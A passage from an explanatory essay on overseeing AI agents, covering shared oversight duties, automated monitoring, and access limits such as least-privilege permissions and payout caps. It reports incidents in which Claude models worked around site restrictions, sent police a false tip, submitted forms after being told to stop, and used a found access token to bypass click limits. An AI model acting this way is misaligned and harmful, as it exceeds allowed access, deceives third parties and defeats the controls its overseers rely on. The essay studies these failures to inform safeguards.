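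It also recommends that organisations using agents share the work of oversight. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, secure access to the relevant records, and specify who can stop an agent or require it to redo its work. Those people need enough time and expertise to do so. The fieldwork shows convincingly that final results can hide serious mistakes, but it doesn't test whether these remedies catch more of them. Some of the remedies would also use up part of the time that agents save.

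Automated checks are largely compatible with this view. Data & Society divides oversight into setting limits before an agent starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. Auto mode takes over much of the monitoring, the part people do worst, and leaves users to set the limits and audit the results. But if users accept the default limits and skim the results, little human oversight remains.

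### Limits on what an agent can reach

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company considered the impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as instructed.

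While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model filled in a real government form after the practice version failed to load.

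To stop these actions, a reviewer would have had to recognise each one as a mistake. Cutting off the live internet would have prevented them all, even if nobody recognised the danger. Review afterwards came too late. Haiku sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had already marked it as spam, but they called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic then built tools to detect and block such behaviour, and they stopped every reported case in testing. Even so, it kept live internet access off for all internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This was sensible, because stopping known cases is little evidence that the tools would stop new ones. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training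 exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. This suggests that training a model to complete tasks can unintentionally make it harder to control.

Limits on access can fail too. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that Claude Mythos 5 had only a restricted ability to click through web pages, so it found an access token in a site's settings file and used it to get map data directly from the server. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, people had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected. Someone therefore has to test whether the limits work, as they would test the reviewer.

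Cutting off an agent's internet access is practical for many evaluations, but customers often need agents that can go online. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and in high-stakes work only for as long as the task lasts. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, the second agent should get only the permissions that part requires.

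A lender could apply this by letting a system approve small loans but making it unable to pay out more than 5,000. Suppose the lender also uses a classifier that misses 11% of improper payments. Without the cap, the missed payments could be of any size. The cap would limit the lender's loss on each one to 5,000, though the classifier would still miss just as many small ones.
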